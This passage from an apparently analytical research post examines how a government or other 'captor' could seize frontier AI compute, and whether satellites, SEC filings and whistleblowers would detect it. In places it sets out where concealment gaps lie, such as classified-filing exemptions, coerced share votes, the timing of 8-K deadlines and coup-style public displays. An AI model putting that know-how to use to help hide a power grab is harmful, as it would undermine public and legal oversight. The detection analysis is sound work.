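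The amount of compute the captor holds doesn't shrink, apart from breakdowns. A captor who only wants to run existing models can therefore ignore the falling share. One who wants to train frontier models can't, because the runs grow about fivefold a year. Starting from 731,000 H100e for a 100-day run, the captured chips would be sufficient for this long:

| What the captor holds | Compute (H100e) | Time until it is too small |
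|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 5 months |
| The five largest sites, if linked | 4.9 million | 14 months |
| All five hyperscalers, if everything could be linked | 26 million | 27 months |

Colossus 1 shows how quickly a leading site can lose its place. It became the largest in September 2024 and doubled in size in February 2025, but New Carlisle overtook it that June, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 now has less than a fifth of the compute of Colossus 2.

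### Who controls the new chips?

A captor who also controls deliveries can keep their share. When the world total has doubled, half of all chips are new. If the captor started with a share s and got a share c of the new chips, they now have:

(s + c) ÷ 2

With 70% of the new chips, the captor stays at 70%. With none, they fall to 35%, and with 90% they rise to 80%.

A captor would need only a few suppliers at each stage of production. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of all AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest. None of these companies manufactures its own chips.

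| Stage | Main companies | Where the work happens | When a stoppage would cut chip deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design and sales | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Mostly the United States | At once, if they stopped selling |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Mostly South Korea, also Taiwan and Japan | Within months |
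| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | The Netherlands | Probably after a year or more |

The US government could direct most deliveries by giving orders to the four American designers and Broadcom, as long as TSMC and the memory makers kept supplying them. Orders to Nvidia alone wouldn't be enough, because Broadcom also ships many of the chips. It shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, totaling two million H100e, or about 25% of what the trend implies for all AI chips sold in that period.

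Most of the chip factories are outside American jurisdiction. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and it also runs packaging lines, which join processors to their memory. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Washington could threaten to cut TSMC off from American equipment, but if Taiwan or South Korea still refused to supply a captor, replacing either would take years.

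Stopping TSMC would require only one target and would freeze everyone's share, including the captor's 70%. A stoppage at ASML would take longer to affect chip deliveries, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. These counts leave out China, where Huawei designs AI chips and domestic factories make many of them. China also has some leverage. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, China supplies more than 5% of US chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths the industry needs. But according to Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed to supply disruptions than the United States.

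American export controls are the best real test of whether a captor could hold rivals back by restricting chip deliveries. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which now has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, and Ahmed (2026) warned in November that it could reach nine, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. So after four years of controls, Chinese labs are only months behind. Smuggling, chips rented abroad and uneven enforcement all helped them, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes US policy as still divided between bargaining with China and enforcing the rules strictly. A captor with tighter control of deliveries might do better, but its rivals would already have millions of chips.

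### Smaller sites become sufficient

Even if the captor stopped every delivery, the chips outside their control would become more useful each year. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

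Suppose an AI service now needs 731,000 H100e, which only five sites have. If that requirement falls 13-fold in a year, to about 56,000, more than 30 of today's mapped sites could run the service. After two years at that rate, it would need about 4,300, less than a fifth of what Germany's JUPITER has. A captor who wanted to deny others the service would have to control five sites at first, but within two years would also have to account for university computers.

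The compute required probably falls more slowly than the price. AI chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, which accounts for only a factor of 1.3 in the price decline. The remaining factor of ten comes from better models and software, and from lower profit margins, which don't reduce the number of chips a service needs. Roodman and Bye suggest companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. That would help explain why prices fall 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later. If the compute required fell 4.7-fold a year, the service in the example would still need about 156,000 H100e after one year.

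The 13-fold figure also applies only to a fixed level of performance. Running the newest models has become more expensive, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). So a captor with most of the world's chips could still use the best models on a scale nobody else could match, while others ran last year's models cheaply.

Those others would not need to steal any weights, because they could use open-weight models, which trail the frontier by four months overall and by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills, by Epoch AI's measures. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. If these lags hold, a captor can't deny anyone the abilities of last year's models, whatever they seize. They could only try to delay better models, and to do that they would have to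 control training.

Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, so their 13-fold figure doesn't show how fast training gets cheaper. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that still holds, matching today's 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days would take about 260,000 H100e a year from now and 91,000 in two years. Between nine and 17 of today's sites are large enough to do that next year, and about 30 will be the year after. The number of sites a captor would need to seize to stop others from training a model as good as today's best would therefore rise from five, even if nobody built another data center.

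## Would a seizure of so few targets be seen?

A captor who wants to train a frontier model has to hold the chips for months, which gives outsiders time to notice. Soldiers at a data center would be in the news within hours, and a listed American company normally has to report a new controlling owner within about a week. A secret order, or a quiet change in who gets computing time, could stay hidden for months because the sites would look the same.

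### Who would notice, and how soon?

Apart from the filing deadline for a new board or shareholder, the times below are rough judgments.

| Form of seizure | Likely first witnesses | How soon | What could keep them quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied buildings | Staff, neighbours, customers | Hours | Cut communications, or a cover story |
| Public order | Everyone | At once | Nothing |
| Secret order | Executives, lawyers, some engineers | Days inside the company, perhaps months outside | Prosecution for revealing classified information |
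| New board or government shareholder | Investors | About a week | Threats to directors, or a false reason for the change |
| Quiet change in computing time | Researchers and the engineers who schedule jobs | Days inside the company, perhaps never outside | Confidentiality agreements, or an ordinary business excuse |

An occupation is the hardest kind of seizure to hide. A large site has technicians, guards and often construction workers, and customers would notice if their computing jobs stopped. The grid operator would also see demand fall if the captor shut the site down, but would see nothing unusual if the chips kept running. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid within seconds of a power line fault, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated. Colossus 2 can draw nearly that much, but it has its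 own gas turbines, so the grid operator might see only part of the drop.

If a seizure is ordered publicly, people will know about it and can respond. The companies can sue, as the steel companies did in 1952, and customers can start moving their work elsewhere.

Fewer people would know about a secret order, but someone would have to carry it out. The company could challenge the order in court, but the judge might seal the case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) notes that courts have been wary of second-guessing the executive branch on national security, though they may step in where Congress has legislated otherwise. The public learned of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic because the company openly refused them. If Anthropic had obeyed a secret order, there might have been no court case.

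Outsiders may not notice if a captor quietly reassigns computing time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute for research and training, which would be enough for a 100-day frontier training run if the company could link its sites. If a captor redirected those chips, ChatGPT's users wouldn't notice, but OpenAI's researchers would, because their experiments would stop. If a captor took capacity from a cloud customer, the customer might blame the chip shortage.

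### What satellite images showed at two sites

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much outsiders can learn about a data center from satellite images. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, took images from known dates of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus 1 in Memphis, and compared them with company announcements, permits and figures from the local utility.

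At Ajman, the images showed that one claim by the developer, Khazna, was premature. Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and a free image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also changed its schedule from opening the site in the third quarter of 2025 to opening an initial phase in December 2026.

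In Memphis, the analyst identified three substations. One was about the same size as another that the utility had rated at 150 megawatts, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. The utility's later figures supported this inference. Estimates based on cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

In spring 2025, local residents chartered a plane and photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, although the study puts the permitted number at 15. xAI hadn't disclosed the extra turbines, but it began removing them after the residents complained. A satellite image from October showed 12.

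These successes all involved new or missing equipment, which a seizure doesn't require. At a finished site, the main visible sign of activity is parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, but the images don't show how fast the fans are turning, so they can't show how much of that capacity is in use. They also can't show who gives the orders or what the chips compute. Epoch AI warned, in a passage quoted by Poliverso, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because rental deals are sometimes secret.

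High-resolution images are also often old. Epoch AI's latest one of Stargate UAE was taken more than a year ago. A short occupation could easily begin and end between two images, and clouds cause further gaps.

Thermal satellite images may help detect some seizures. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that maps heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that such images can distinguish a running data center from an idle one. According to DataCentreNews UK, thermal imaging works day and night, and the company says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. If SatVu is right, analysts could spot a forced shutdown within hours. They still couldn't detect a seizure this way if the captor kept the site running, because the chips give off the same heat regardless of who controls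 them.

### What a listed company has to report

Securities disclosure rules cover some of what satellites miss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires listed companies to report important events on Form 8-K. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains which events count. Separate disclosure rules cover investors who buy large shareholdings.

| Event | Filing | Deadline |
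|---|---|---|
| Someone gains control of the company | 8-K, naming them and their share of the votes | Four business days |
| A director or top executive leaves or joins | 8-K | Four business days |
| The company changes its bylaws | 8-K, unless already disclosed | Four business days |
| The company signs an important contract outside its ordinary business, or ends one early | 8-K | Four business days |
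| The company privately sells more than 1% of a class of its shares | 8-K | Four business days |
| An investor who wants control passes 5% of a class of shares | Schedule 13D | Five business days, then two for each major change |
| A large institution passes 5% without wanting control | Schedule 13G | 45 days after the quarter ends |

Weekends make the real delay longer. A company has until Friday to report a Monday event, but until the following Thursday to report a Friday event, according to WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024). Companies can't apply for the usual extension, according to FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*.

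The SEC (2023) cut the deadline for investors to file Schedule 13D from 10 days to five business days because it thought the public should learn sooner about attempts to take control of a company. Goodwin's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules Governing Schedule 13D and Schedule 13G* (2023) reports that institutions not seeking control previously had until 45 days after the end of the year to file.

These rules would expose most open changes of control. If a company sold the government 5% of its shares, the sale would be well over the 1% threshold. A director who resigned over a disagreement about how the company was run could also alert the public, because the company has to describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director provides. But a director under threat might cite family reasons instead.

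Coerced votes are much harder to detect. US law treats anyone with the power to direct how shares are voted as an owner of those shares, so a captor who secretly dictated Page's and Brin's votes would in principle have to file a Schedule 13D, but probably wouldn't. Alphabet's share register would stay the same, and its board might too.

The other large gap is for contracts made in the ordinary course of business. The SEC's guide gives the example of a retail chain, which generally doesn't have to report the lease on one more shop. A cloud company could probably also leave a contract for additional government computing unreported, unless the contract was unusually large. Signing through a subsidiary wouldn't avoid the rule, because SEC guidance (2017) applies it to subsidiaries too. But a company that only moves chips between internal teams has no contract to report.

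Investors might eventually see such a shift in the company's accounts, for example as slower cloud growth. They may soon have to wait longer for those accounts, because the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting companies publish full reports twice a year instead of quarterly. Covington's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) notes that companies would still have to file 8-Ks (reports of major events). The change would therefore mainly help a captor whose seizure hadn't triggered one.

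Unlisted companies are mostly exempt from these rules, as Anthropic was before its November listing. Foreign chip owners such as G42 may not have to file anything in the United States.

### How national security changes the rules

A US government that seized compute in secret could classify the order. A 1968 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, forbids companies to include classified information in their SEC filings. A similar rule with the same title, listed in the eCFR, covers share offerings.

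But the rule requires the company to replace the missing information with a statement from a government agency that the information is classified or that a decision on classifying it is pending. Investors would then know that the company had left something out, but not what. This would be weak evidence of a seizure at Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle, because they already do classified work for the government.

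The government is also limited in what it can classify. Under the presidential order in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, it can classify only information that it owns, controls, produced or had produced. A seizure order clearly qualifies. A company's own count of its chips wouldn't automatically qualify, though officials could argue that details of work done for them do.

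Another exemption, for national security, could make payments harder for auditors to trace, but it doesn't obviously excuse a company from reporting a change of control. The text in the U.S. Code (2011) lifts only duties about keeping accurate books and internal controls. In May 2006 President George W. Bush gave his intelligence director, John Negroponte, the power to grant the exemption. Talking Biz News' *SEC filings may not be as good in disclosure* (2006), relaying a BusinessWeek story, described it more broadly, as excusing companies from their usual accounting and disclosure obligations. The White House wouldn't say whether any president had ever used the power.

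CounselBrief's *8-K Reference* says that the Justice Department can delay a company's report of a cyberattack by up to 120 days on national security grounds. That is longer than a 100-day training run, but the delay would matter only if the captor had taken control by hacking.

### Why a captor might want to be seen

A captor may want a seizure to be seen. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed when the plotters convince everyone that they have already won. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of them successful, and interviewed participants for 300 hours. He studied seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991 in detail.

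Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers alive.

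Plotters therefore try to seize the main broadcaster and announce that the army has joined them, often before it has. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact". The Soviet plotters of 1991 had more military power than their opponents but failed to do this. Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off the attack on parliament.

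Success rates by rank fit the theory but don't prove it. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers from the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and other officers 29%. In Singh's theory, senior officers succeed more often because they can more easily make a coup look inevitable. But they may also be better at judging when to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until the odds justify the danger, so a success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. If so, junior officers might fail more often because they accept worse odds.

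The weight Singh puts on broadcasts faces stronger objections. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country. He also points to Turkey in 2016, where the plotters took over a television station but still lost. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that a Ghanaian coup in 1967 collapsed when loyal officers arrested the plotters, an outcome that seems to have depended more on loyalty than on messaging.

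Even so, the theory suggests why someone might seize a famous data center. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook, Military Coup Edition*, Singh says that a parliament building has no tactical relevance in a coup and that plotters take it for its symbolic value. Colossus 2 has about 4% of the world's compute, so seizing it would do little to deny compute to others. But if the other chip owners saw it seized and concluded that resistance was pointless, they might hand over much more compute.

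A convincing public display could greatly help a captor who needs many companies to obey. If 20 companies decide independently and the display raises each one's chance of obeying from 90% to 99%, the chance that they all obey rises from 12% to 82%. A captor who needs just one company gains much less, and publicity would give opponents time to organise. A captor who only wants to use the compute should therefore prefer secrecy, while one who wants to deny it to everyone else has reasons to act publicly.

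The display needn't involve soldiers. Singh told On the Media that the stronger the plotters are, the quicker and quieter the coup. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* describes how Turkey's army intervened in politics in 2007 by posting a statement on its website. A joint announcement by five chief executives might work as well as sending troops to five sites.

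The comparison with coups is limited because officers often have to choose a side within hours and risk being shot if they choose wrongly, while a company can agree in public but work slowly, or it can sue. Some companies may also be able to answer the captor's broadcast, since Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and SpaceX owns X. But a captor who controlled those three companies would have power over online media that the Turkish plotters never had.

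### Does a short list make the targets easier to watch?

A short list of targets is cheaper to watch. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution satellite image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $2,000 per image, weekly images of the five largest sites would cost about $520,000 a year, compared with about $10 million for all 99 mapped sites. Journalists could also get to know the workers at five sites much better than those at 99.

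But a short list also means fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose 50 people at a company know about a secret order, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that the secret gets out is about 40% in the first month and 78% within three months. With 20 companies and 1,000 people who know, it would almost certainly get out in the first month. The 1% is invented, and fear could make it much lower, but a captor who needs only one company has a better chance of keeping the secret.

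If a captor took over a chip owner on a Friday, the 8-K filing wouldn't be due for six days. Colossus 2 could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in five days. A frontier run would take it about 50 days, so most of the run would remain when the filing came out. A captor who already had the weights and only wanted to run the model could do a lot in those six days.

Detecting a seizure helps only if someone can respond. If a foreign army seized a site, the US government could act on a warning. If the US government seized it, the warning would have to reach courts, Congress, the states or the public, and a court case can take weeks. Early detection would then help mainly by letting other companies refuse to cooperate before they receive their own orders.

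A short list of targets therefore helps most in detecting physical occupation and least in detecting control at company level. Five sites are easy to watch, but a captor who controls the companies that own them has no reason to change how the sites look. Detecting that kind of seizure depends on reports from people inside the companies, which more satellite images wouldn't replace.

### Signs that would separate the cases

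Most of the possible signs also have innocent explanations:

| Observable sign | Seizure it might indicate | More ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| A site's heat and power demand drop sharply together | Occupation or forced shutdown | Grid fault or maintenance |
| The site runs normally, but several customers lose capacity at once | Order to the chip owner, public or secret | Chip shortage or delayed construction |
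| Part of a company's filing is missing, with an agency's statement in its place | Secret order | Existing defence work |
| Several directors leave within weeks, or the company reports a new controlling owner | Coerced change of control | Takeover or planned succession |
| Products work normally, but research stalls and senior researchers leave | Quiet change in computing time | A large unannounced training run, or better offers elsewhere |
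| Rival companies announce the same concession on the same day | Captor trying to make the outcome look settled | Voluntary industry agreement |

Several signs together are more informative than one. If customers of three cloud companies lost capacity in the same week while the sites gave off as much heat as before, a shortage would be a less convincing explanation, especially if new chips were still arriving. A missing passage in a filing would mean more if a director had just resigned without giving a clear reason.

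A seizure might produce almost none of these signs if the founder of a company with no cloud customers were threatened into giving the orders. Meta is the clearest example, because Zuckerberg could redirect most of its compute without a shareholder vote, a new contract or any visible change at its sites. The first evidence would probably come from engineers who couldn't find out whose jobs they were running.
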